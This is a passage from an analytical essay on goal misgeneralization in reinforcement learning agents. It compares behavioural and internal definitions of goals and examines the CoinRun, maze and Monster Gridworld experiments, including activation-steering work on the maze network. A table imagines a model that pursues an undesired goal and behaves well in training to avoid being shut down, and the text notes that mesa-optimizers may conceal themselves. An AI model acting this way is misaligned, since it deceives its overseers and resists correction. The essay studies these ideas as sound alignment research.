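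Laurent Orseau, an author of the original agents-and-devices paper, ran a check of the definition in a small gridworld. The possible goals were all the accessible squares, with a reward of 1 for being on the chosen square. He compared four kinds of behaviour, with these results (the costs are negative log probabilities):

| Behaviour | Agent cost | Device cost | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
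| Reaches the goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after its own starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start to any position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The mixtures imply odds of about eight million to one that the misgeneralizing policy is an agent, and about fourteen to one that the policy that gets stuck is a device. They correctly classify the misgeneralizing policy and the fully successful one the same way, and the test reward then distinguishes the two.

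This was a fairly easy test. The policy that got stuck had memorized one route and behaved randomly everywhere else, so the result shows the method can distinguish heading for a square from wandering. Someone who doubts that the CoinRun agent has a goal thinks it follows a competent rule, like the wall-following triangle in the original agents-and-devices experiments, but none of the four policies was of that kind.

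Langosco and colleagues did not compute the mixtures for CoinRun or the Procgen mazes. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the computation "quickly becomes intractable for large and complex environments". One could construct the agent mixture by training a network on each possible reward and recording its runs, but they call this intractable too.

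For the games, they instead "hypothesize" a behavioural objective and consider it enough that a plausible proxy exists. Their further tests on CoinRun compared two goals, "move right" and "move to the wall", whereas Definition 2.1 requires comparing goals with devices. So they still rely on the informal judgement of 2021 when they call "move right" a proxy goal. The calculation might support that judgement, but this isn't certain, because in the example of twenty steps along a corridor the verdict changed with the number of goals the observer considered.

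### Capabilities and goals at DeepMind

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply to any learning system, including language models that learn from a few examples in a prompt. They start with a provisional definition of a capability. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with how long it would take to learn the task from scratch. Tuning can mean rewriting the prompt or training the model on a little more data.

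A model's behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if the model already performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goals are thus the capabilities that a model displays unprompted. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, three things are true:

- the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

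The first requirement is not part of Langosco and colleagues' definition, so the two definitions can give different results for a variant of CoinRun in which the test levels contain invisible coins in random places. The agent runs to the right as usual, misses many of the coins and earns little reward. If the agent mixture predicts its runs better than the device mixture does, this is goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1. Shah and colleagues would not count it, because no quick tuning could teach the agent to find coins it cannot see.

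The original agent probably meets the requirement when coins are visible, since it can already jump and dodge and would only need to learn where to go. Results from agents that saw randomly placed coins in 2 percent of their training levels don't quite establish this, because the definition concerns how quickly an agent that has already learned to run past the coin could change.

Shah and colleagues also require less in another respect, because a goal does not have to describe the behavior better than a mechanical rule does. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions like "j + o − 6", in which the user is first asked for the two unknown values. When then given "6 + 2", Gopher replied "What's 6?" They describe its misgeneralized goal as querying the user at least once before answering. "Always start with a question" would be an equally good description,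 but under their definition that does not rule out the goal. Shah and colleagues do say that their examples should involve a "non-trivial" task on which the model is close to optimal, but they leave it to the reader to judge what is trivial.

Goals in this sense also belong to a policy in a particular setting, so the same policy can have different goals in different settings. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it, and shields protect it from them. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around and learned to favour shields. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all gone after a while, yet these agents still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. They did collect some apples, and Shah and colleagues place the agents' test goal in the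 middle of a spectrum between wanting shields always and wanting them only when there are monsters. Someone giving an internal account would look for something that stays the same across both settings and explains the mixture.

### Goal misgeneralization with and without search

Neither definition requires a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", and that either phenomenon can occur without the other. (They concede in a footnote that a sufficiently broad definition of mesa-optimization might make goal misgeneralization equivalent to its misaligned form.) Shah and colleagues are less careful on this point when they call mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization, since a network could search for ways to achieve exactly the intended objective. All four combinations are possible:

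| | Searches on an internal objective | Does not search |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal misgeneralization** | An imagined model that plans towards an undesired goal and behaves well in training to avoid being shut down | A mouse that has learned a table of moves to the top right corner and follows it after the cheese has moved |
| **No goal misgeneralization** | A mouse that plans a route to the cheese wherever it is | The gridworld policy that memorized one route and moves randomly elsewhere |

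The imagined model comes from Shah and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues point out that a mesa-optimizer can cause trouble even without goal misgeneralization, because it may pursue the right objective by bad means. Their example is a prediction system that makes its own predictions come true.

Under the behavioural definitions, CoinRun and Monster Gridworld belong in the top row, but the test runs do not show which column they belong in. DeepMind's agent learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert. When Shah and colleagues paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner and lost reward, which also puts it in the top row. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which puts the same network in the bottom row. If it did any search, it presumably did so in both cases.

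### Definitions since 2025

Recent papers mostly define goals in terms of behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a goal as a reward function and say that a misgeneralizing policy behaves "as if" it were pursuing the proxy goal. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. One example is a maze with the cheese in the corner. They prove that when distinguishing levels are rare enough, training may produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal.

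Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, that 2 percent of training levels are distinguishing, and that training stops within 0.05 of the best possible average. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average, so training may stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they prove only that this can happen, and the CoinRun agents went for the coin much more reliably when it was placed randomly in 2 percent of training levels. They also prove that ideal training prevents the failure if an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. These results don't depend on whether the network represents a corner, which is a practical advantage of a behavioural definition. Yet in a caption to a picture of the maze, they write that the adversary moves the cheese until the agent "internalizes the correct goal".

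*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise assumes two utility functions that have the same optimal policies in training and very different ones elsewhere. An agent misgeneralizes if it is robustly capable with respect to the wrong one. The proof assumes that this agent has a correct subjective model of its environment, which, according to the paper, robust capability "all but guarantees" under certain definitions. If that is right, a strong enough behavioural requirement also constrains the agent's beliefs, but two test distributions for a coin cover far fewer situations than this kind of robustness does.

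*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both 2022 papers for its definition, then studies how well one can predict an agent's behaviour from the way it was trained. It covers more than 100 training pipelines, with over 250 test environments for each. Its focus on prediction is close to the approach Shah favoured in 2021, since a correct prediction is useful whatever one thinks a goal is.

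*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the split between goals and capabilities a sensible abstraction "from a behavioral standpoint", but it works with agents whose designers built goals in as a component. These agents explicitly propose targets and estimate whether they can reach them. Goal misgeneralization can then mean adopting a bad target, and a better estimator can reject the target before the agent acts on it.

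Works that cite the coin experiment as evidence of risk tend to use stronger language. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that the agent "in fact learns" the goal of going to the end of the level. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the definition of Langosco and colleagues and treats mesa-optimization as a separate route to a bad goal, one that may conceal itself. But it too describes misgeneralization as the way a wrong goal "is learned". The CoinRun experiments support these statements if "goal" is meant in the behavioural sense, but claims about a goal inside the network need other evidence.

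## Many goals fit the same behaviour

Someone who uses "goal" only in the behavioural sense still has to say which goal the CoinRun agent has. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the CoinRun paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) wrote in one place that the agent had learned to "reach the far right end of the level", and in another that it had replaced the true reward with a simple rule about actions, "move right". A third possibility is that it heads for the wall, since the coin always lay next to one. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* adds a goal that includes the coin, "Pick up coin and go to end of level".

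All four fit the training levels. Moving the coin counts against the last one, because the agent runs past it, but the other three all predict this. Separating them takes other changes to the level:

| Goal | If the character can pass through the end wall | If the level runs from right to left |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the wall and stay there | stops at the wall, or comes back to it | runs left |
| Reach the end of the level | depends on whether the level ends at the wall or beyond it | runs left |
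| Move right | runs through the wall | stays at the right-hand edge |

### A wall that the agent can run through

For the 2022 version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. They reasoned that an agent whose goal was the wall should stay there, or return to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and carried on to the right every time, so the true rate of carrying on is very probably above 97 percent.

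They also tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They then calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate. The end wall's pixels had at least as much influence as the coin's, though they noted that the coin might still matter somewhat. In a typical run through the passable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training.

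Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor's goal was to move right and the critic's was to move to the wall. The test rules out an actor that wants to reach the wall and stay there, but it is weaker evidence against one that only wants to touch the wall. In training, a level ended as soon as the character collected the coin beside the wall, so the algorithm never rewarded or discouraged anything it did afterwards. An agent that only wanted to touch the wall would have met its goal and could then have done anything, including running on. The test also can't distinguish a goal of getting as far right as possible from a habit of pressing right, since both take the character through the wall.

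It isn't clear that the critic has a goal. It was trained to forecast reward, so a high estimate at the wall could equally well be a mistaken belief that reward is about to arrive. Someone taking the intentional stance can say that the actor and the critic want different things, or that the actor wants something and the critic is wrong about where the reward is. The 950 images and the 114 runs fit both descriptions.

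A level that runs from right to left would help to distinguish the goal of moving right from the goal of reaching the end. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests much the same test in a footnote. But the result might be hard to interpret. If the character stayed at the right-hand edge, the agent's goal might be to go right, or it might be to reach the end, with the agent never having learned to run left.

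### Yellow things and colour channels

The maze agent that had learned to reach yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 percent of runs. In the 2021 version of the paper, a similar agent that had learned to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. It seems natural to say that both agents want yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out where this preference comes from. They first noticed that the game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the network receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. If the two objects disappear independently, and an agent with no preference chooses at random whenever it can see both or neither, it will still go to the gem in about 65 percent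 of runs. Poor visibility could therefore explain part of the 89 percent, but probably not all of it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze without this problem and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. They changed only the random seed, which affects the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many of them chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

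This probably happens because the network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, with no separate value for yellow. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that relies on the green grid can miss a red line and go to the yellow gem, which makes it seem to like yellow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how strongly each of another 100 agents preferred a green line to a red one on plain black backgrounds. The strength of this preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. This reasonably supports the explanation, but there were exceptions. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape.

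A human observer thinks of the goal as "yellow" because people see yellow. "Whatever is bright in the green grid" predicts the choice between the gem and the red line equally well, and for some agents it is the better description once the line is green. No single description fits all the agents, even though they were trained the same way. Of another 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well.

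### When a goal becomes a list of habits

Sometimes an observer can't find a simple goal that fits the behaviour and has to add a qualification. Langosco and colleagues, for example, described the Keys and Chests agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest that training favoured keys partly because keys are a less sparse target than opened chests.

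The word "sometimes" doesn't predict when the agent will visit a chest. A more useful patch would give a key a value of 1 and a chest a value of c, and assume that the agent weighs these values against the distance to each object. An observer could estimate c from a few levels and then predict which object the agent will approach in new ones. The patch has made the goal more accurate if the same c keeps predicting the agent's choices, but if every level needs its own c, the observer is only recording what the agent did.

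We can apply the same standard to Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, in which an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists three goals that might do similarly well in training:

- collect shields and apples;
- collect shields while there are monsters, and otherwise apples;
- collect exactly five shields, then apples.

The agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, which favours the goal of collecting shields over the goal of collecting them only while monsters remain. The second goal would still have been a good one despite its condition, because shields are only useful against monsters. A rational agent that cared about apples would stop collecting shields once the monsters had gone, without needing a special rule. The condition in "exactly five shields" is more arbitrary, although there were five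 monsters in training.

A condition therefore does little harm if it follows from what the agent is supposed to want, or if it correctly predicts enough new cases to be worth stating. In the terms of the agents-and-devices test, it should save more nats in predicting the behaviour than it takes to state. No exact number of conditions turns a goal into a list of habits, but the goal has become such a list when most of the predictive success comes from the conditions and the observer could drop the goal without predicting any worse.

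### Every policy is optimal for something

With enough patching, an observer can do for any policy what Hubinger and colleagues did for the brick, and find a goal that it achieves perfectly. Take a policy π that chooses the action π(s) when the screen is s, and define a reward for taking action a on that screen:

R(s, a) = 0 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise.

No policy can earn more than 0 in total, and π earns exactly 0, so π is optimal. The same argument works for a look-up table, a mouse that walks in circles, and the CoinRun agent if it always takes its most probable action. People often give this construction with a reward of 1 for the chosen action and 0 for any other, but in a game that can end early, an agent might then earn more by taking a different action to keep the game going. McGregor and colleagues proved something similar by attributing strange beliefs to the system, whereas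 the argument here requires only a strange reward and lets the beliefs be perfectly accurate.

In 2018, Rohin Shah used this kind of argument against a popular line of reasoning about AI risk. Theorems in decision theory show that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Since a very intelligent system should have consistent preferences, some people concluded that it would pursue goals in the worrying sense of steering the world towards some outcome. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's reply that maximizing some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed.

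The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, claiming that coherence arguments do imply some pressure towards goals. This need not conflict with the two premises. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Such a pressure could still affect how systems develop over time. But the maze network has stopped learning, so the fact that its moves are optimal for something isn't enough to show that it has a goal in any interesting sense.

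### What narrows the field

Orseau and colleagues can give the same reply here that they can give to McGregor and colleagues, since R takes as long to describe as the policy itself. An observer also can't use R to predict what the network will do in a new maze, because they must find out what it does there before they can write R down for that maze.

Restricting the possible goals can greatly reduce the number of policies that are optimal for at least one of them. Consider a maze with 31 open squares, four possible moves on each, and only one route between any two squares. There are 4³¹ policies, or about 4.6 billion billion, that always make the same move from the same square. Suppose the only permitted goals are to reach a particular square by the shortest route. Each goal then determines the move on every square except the target, where the mouse may do anything, so each of the 31 goals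 has four optimal policies. At most 124 of the 4.6 billion billion policies are therefore optimal for any of these goals, and a policy chosen at random would almost certainly not be among them.

*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) assumes complete ignorance of where actions lead, so it treats all possible environments as equally likely. Once the value function is fixed, a given policy is optimal in only a small subset of those environments. Learning that a policy is optimal can therefore be very informative if the observer named the goal beforehand, but it is uninformative if any goal will do.

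These replies rule out R, but they don't show which goal to prefer when several are short and predict well. "Move right" and "reach the end of the level" both meet these conditions. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, and Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from it. Some rewards lead to the same behaviour in every situation, as when one is double another, so no experiment can distinguish them. Others lead to different behaviour, but only in situations the observer hasn't seen. The rival goals for CoinRun do lead to different behaviour in some situations, which is why the test with the passable wall could rule one out.

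Training itself may also favour simple goals. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues that a simple goal needs fewer of the network's parameters, so more settings of the weights implement it. With three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a plane of solutions and fixing two leaves only a line, so a training algorithm is more likely to end up on the plane. The post presents this as a guess and reports no experiments. One commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more.

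Even if the guess is right, it might not help much in choosing a description. Relying on the red grid seems about as simple as relying on the green one, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek got both kinds of agent by changing the seed. Simplicity also depends on how the goal is represented, since "yellow" is one word in English but a combination of two grids in the network's input.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

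Rajcic and Søgaard argue from difficulties like these that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One of their targets is MEG, which scores how much better a goal predicts a policy than random guessing does. They imagine a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every way of moving is equally good at getting cheese, so random wandering is indistinguishable from searching for it. All policies get a MEG of zero, which is also the highest score possible there, so they say that every policy is equally goal-directed towards cheese.

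In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so moving randomly again works as well as trying to get there. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard think that how this result applies depends on how the modeller represents the mouse's choices and what counts as affecting the goal.

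I don't think either case is very damaging to MEG, since a score of zero can mean that this grid provides no evidence about the goal. Someone who wants to test whether the mouse likes cheese can add cheese to the grid. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the method of Everitt and colleagues, which takes a system's abilities into account, could help with such cases. Still, the black hole case resembles the original CoinRun levels, where any character that keeps moving right and survives ends up at the coin.

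The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or just claim it for later. If a list of propositions describes a goal, one can always add another to get a slightly more specific goal. Replacing a proposition with one it implies, or one that closely resembles it, raises the same difficulty. For the maze agent, "reach the corner" and "reach the corner within 1,000 steps" both fit any set of runs in which it arrives in time. Experimenters can easily test many such differences in a simulated maze, but they can never test all of them.

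Rajcic and Søgaard then put two mice in the grid that move at the same time, each reacting to the other's decision. The causal diagram now has loops, and methods for working out what each mouse should do soon become impractical. This is a serious limitation for systems that deal with people or other agents, but it doesn't affect the lone agents in CoinRun and the maze.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system has its own problems. One is multiple realizability, meaning that very different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. Two networks might reach the cheese by different algorithms, and a single network might contain several. Another is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The agents that found lines through a single colour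 grid are close to real examples.

They also cite research on real mice in which brain activity tracked an animal's progress through a task. They take this to mean that the mice didn't need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. If so, a researcher looking for a stored goal could miss what was guiding the animal.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be read from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks that involved separating two clouds of artificial data points. They then used another classifier, called a probe, to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks do not directly encode their goals.

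Unlike a game-playing policy, the linear classifier in this experiment only decides which side of a boundary a point falls on. Its answers don't affect what it receives next, so it wouldn't have a goal even on Butlin's fairly permissive account. The probes failed to identify which data a network had learned to sort, which isn't obviously the same as failing to identify what an agent is trying to reach.

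The result is also rather surprising. Suppose one task separates points by their first coordinate and the other by their second. A single-layer network would put most of its weight on the relevant coordinate, and a simple probe should detect this. The failure may therefore have more to do with the details of the set-up than with goals. In a network with a hidden layer, for example, reordering the hidden units along with their connections does not change the output. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, which makes raw weights hard to compare across networks.

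A researcher studying the maze agent can avoid that comparison by keeping one network's weights fixed, moving the cheese and seeing which activations change. Arghal and colleagues' probes, which read a language model's activations rather than its weights, did recover the goal's rough position. Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment is a reasonable warning against expecting all networks to store a goal in the same place, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular policy has a target representation.

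Overall, they conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They would prefer researchers to simulate agents in realistic settings and observe how goal-directed behaviour develops. They don't object to the measures as practical tools, as long as the modelling assumptions are stated explicitly.

The point about fit seems right, but it leaves more objectivity than the conclusion suggests. Once two models are stated precisely, which one predicts better doesn't depend on the observer. "It wants to reach the wall and stay there" failed in all 114 runs, and would have failed for any observer. The runs did not rule out "It wants to get as far right as possible" or a habit of pressing right.

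## What was found inside the maze agent

Experimenters can change the maze network's activations as well as the maze. Mini and colleagues did this with the network trained with cheese always somewhere in the top right 5×5 region, and their study is the most direct test so far of the internal accounts of goals. They found fairly good evidence of an internal target for the cheese, the goal the designers intended, but much weaker evidence of one for the top right corner, the proxy goal.

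### When the mouse goes to the cheese

The team first tried to predict the mouse's choices from the maze's layout. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split, so that the mouse had to choose between them. They called the square where the routes split the decision square.

Someone who always guessed that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been right in 71.4 percent of these mazes. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, was right in 82.4 percent. It used three distances:

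- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9 percent, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it did not go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner.

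The third distance, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, is the most surprising. An agent that only maximized discounted reward would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, and would ignore that the cheese was just behind a wall. Mini and colleagues concluded that visual closeness to the cheese draws the mouse towards it. They were cautious about this because straight-line distance and step distance from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886). The effect is also less consistent across the other networks in the series. In three of the 13 they checked, straight-line distance from the decision square had no weight, and in one it had the opposite sign.

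Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing "multiple, context-dependent goals". The regression shows that the choice depends on context, but it would show the same for a heuristic such as "turn towards cheese that looks close, and otherwise head for the top right". If visual closeness really matters, that fits the heuristic slightly better than it fits a mouse that compares routes.

### Eleven channels and a swap

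About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid (32,768 numbers in all). A position in the grid corresponds roughly to a position on the screen. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese to the left, the positive patch moved left too. They looked through the other channels and found ten more that visibly tracked the cheese.

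A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To find out whether these channels affected its moves, and whether they did so by carrying the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues used activation resampling:

1. Run the network on a maze, A, and record its action probabilities.
2. Generate another maze, B, with different walls but with the cheese in the same place.
3. Run the network on B and save the values of the 11 channels.
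4. Run the network on A again, but overwrite the 11 channels with the values from B before the remaining layers do their work.
5. Compare the new action probabilities with the original ones.
6. Repeat the procedure with a maze B that has its cheese somewhere else.

If the 11 channels carry only the cheese's location, the first swap should change nothing, because it replaces one record of that location with another record of the same location. The second swap should make the mouse act as if the cheese were where it is in B.

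Across 200 mazes, the first swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11 percent of cases, and the second in 40 percent. The channels therefore influence the mouse's choice largely through the cheese's location. As Mini and colleagues acknowledge, they must also carry other information that affects the choice, since the first swap still changed some actions.

An appendix reports a less impressive result. For the first 30 mazes, the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square, and also swapped 11 other channels chosen at random:

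| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts. Yet swapping those channels disturbed the mouse more than swapping random ones did, even when the cheese was in the same place, and Mini and colleagues found these figures weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely correct. They suspect they had picked channels with an unusually large effect on behaviour. They also point out that an average over all squares can't distinguish many small changes from a few at important junctions. This is a reasonable defence, because the mouse has little to decide on most squares of a corridor.

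### Redirecting the mouse

The team then tried to send the mouse to squares they chose. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to the chosen square, and left the weights and the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted every open square in turn. They scored each target by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route. If a route has two moves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, the score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

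On a ten-step route, a mouse with a score of 0.647 makes all ten moves without a mistake or a pause about 1.3 percent of the time, and one with a score of 0.695 does so about 2.6 percent of the time. Neither the scores nor these percentages are success rates, because the mouse can still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn. It will reach the target more often than the percentages suggest, but the edit gives only partial control.

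Control was weakest for squares far from the route to the top right corner. When edits targeted these squares, the mouse often went to the corner anyway, and in some mazes its most likely path did not change. In a comment on Mini and colleagues' first write-up, a team member guessed that edits in the largest mazes succeeded about half the time for the top left and about 14 percent of the time for the bottom right. Still, edits raised the average score at every distance from the route, so they had some effect even for distant targets.

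Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues took this as a sign that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they hadn't found. They described its goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable".

### Wanting the cheese or locating it

In the first write-up, the team called channel 55 part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivations". A reader asked why it wasn't simply the network's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief should change when the cheese moves. A team member replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target, which tracks the cheese if there is any. On this usage, changing where the network locates the cheese also changes the motivation. The team member added that any motivation must eventually reduce to operations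 that don't look like motivation.

The edited mouse's moves fit either a false belief about the cheese or a new desire, but editing channel 55 looks much more like changing the belief. The mouse tends to ignore edited locations far from the corner route, just as it tends to ignore real cheese there. The edit seems to represent cheese at a location, and something later in the network still determines whether the mouse goes there.

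Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and called the difference between the two sets of activations the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations throughout the mouse's run, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made its behaviour incoherent.

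Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place on the screen. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another maze with cheese in the same place, and it did, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of the original position. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector had exactly the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. Adding the vector did not attract the mouse more strongly to the cheese. Grietzer's suggestion explains this too, because the network could already detect the cheese perfectly well.

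A critic can therefore describe the 11 channels as perceptual features that feed a steering rule. One member of the team answered that channels such as 42 and 88 both encode the cheese's location but seem to make the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. If so, whether the mouse pursues the cheese depends partly on which channel carries the location. But the team had only preliminary evidence, and they admitted in the first write-up that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels.

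### Looking for the corner

Mini and colleagues did not report any channels that track the top right corner. The closest thing they had was another vector. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, described it in a blog post in March 2023. He took a maze and made a second version with a corridor opened up to the extreme top right of the grid, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the modified one. (The formula in the main text of the later paper has the two mazes the other way round, but an appendix agrees with Turner.)

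Adding this "top-right vector" drew the mouse more strongly to the corner. In some mazes where the unedited mouse had settled in a dead end lower down, adding the vector took it all the way up. Combining it with the cheese vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. But subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less inclined to go there, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

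The paper's hypothesis is that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top right, and that the vector increases it. Subtracting the vector should then lower the priority, but it didn't. Perhaps more plausibly, the vector carries the information that there is an open corridor at the top right, since that was the only difference between the two mazes. Adding it would make later layers respond as if the corridor were there. Subtracting it in a maze without such a corridor would do little because there would be little to remove, just as adding the cheese vector does little when the cheese is already visible.

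Turner also found that a vector from a small maze could draw the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Small mazes have padding around them, so the small maze's top right corner was probably near the middle of the screen. If that is the reason, the vector represents a fixed place on the screen rather than the top right corner of whichever maze the mouse is in.

The network might not need to represent the corner. *Impoola* (2025) modifies the IMPALA design these networks are based on, and reports that the standard version relies more on the absolute positions of things in the image. The last layers of a standard network can treat the same feature differently depending on where it appears. Training could therefore have built the pull towards the corner into the weights alone, although nobody has shown that this happened in the maze network.

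*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a July 2023 project from the ARENA training programme, found more direct evidence of a steering rule in the same network. Some channels in the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose the action, correspond to directions. High activity in channel 121 goes with moving up, and high activity in channel 73 goes with moving right.

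When the cheese is in the region used in training, these channels point to it very reliably. In one test on decision squares where channel 73 was highly active, the mouse went right in 98 percent of cases, and the cheese was always in that direction. When the cheese was outside the region, the mouse still went right in 98 percent of cases, but right led to the cheese in only 33 percent and to the corner in 65 percent. The last layers apparently respond to the signal as before, but the signal no longer reliably indicates where the cheese is.

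The project also tested whether channel 121 causes the mouse to go up. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is usually a mistake, the mouse found the cheese 40 percent of the time normally and 52 percent of the time with channel 121 set to zero. The project's hypothesis is that many components each push for a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and the final layers add up the pushes.

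This picture needs neither a stored corner nor a comparison of routes at the final stage. But it doesn't explain how the earlier layers take account of the walls and compute that the way to the corner is up from this particular square. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) tried one maze in which the mouse could go up or take a left turn that led towards the corner, and the network gave the left turn a probability of 96 percent. They also saw traces of the mouse's position spreading along the corridors in an early layer. They thought this might be the start of a flood fill, which spreads outward from a starting point through every connected square, but they described the patterns as fuzzy and did not test the idea.

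Trim and Grayston also made saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture influences an action. In a maze with the cheese in the bottom left, a broad area at the top right had a strong influence and the cheese had very little. This shows that the network's choice depends on what is in that area. We would expect that whether the network has a target there or follows a rule about walls near the corner.

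### What the internal accounts conclude

These findings don't change Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that a trained policy is generally not an agent, because the network's weights stay fixed whatever its channels carry. Butlin's account doesn't depend on the channels either, because it counts the network's moves as actions based on how the network learned them.

Mini and colleagues found neither a set of candidate routes in the network nor anything that scores them, which is the kind of search that Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer. This is only weak evidence that the network doesn't search, because they weren't looking for search specifically, but there is no positive case yet for calling it a mesa-optimizer. There is also no positive case yet for calling it an agent, if an agent must model the outcomes of its possible actions.

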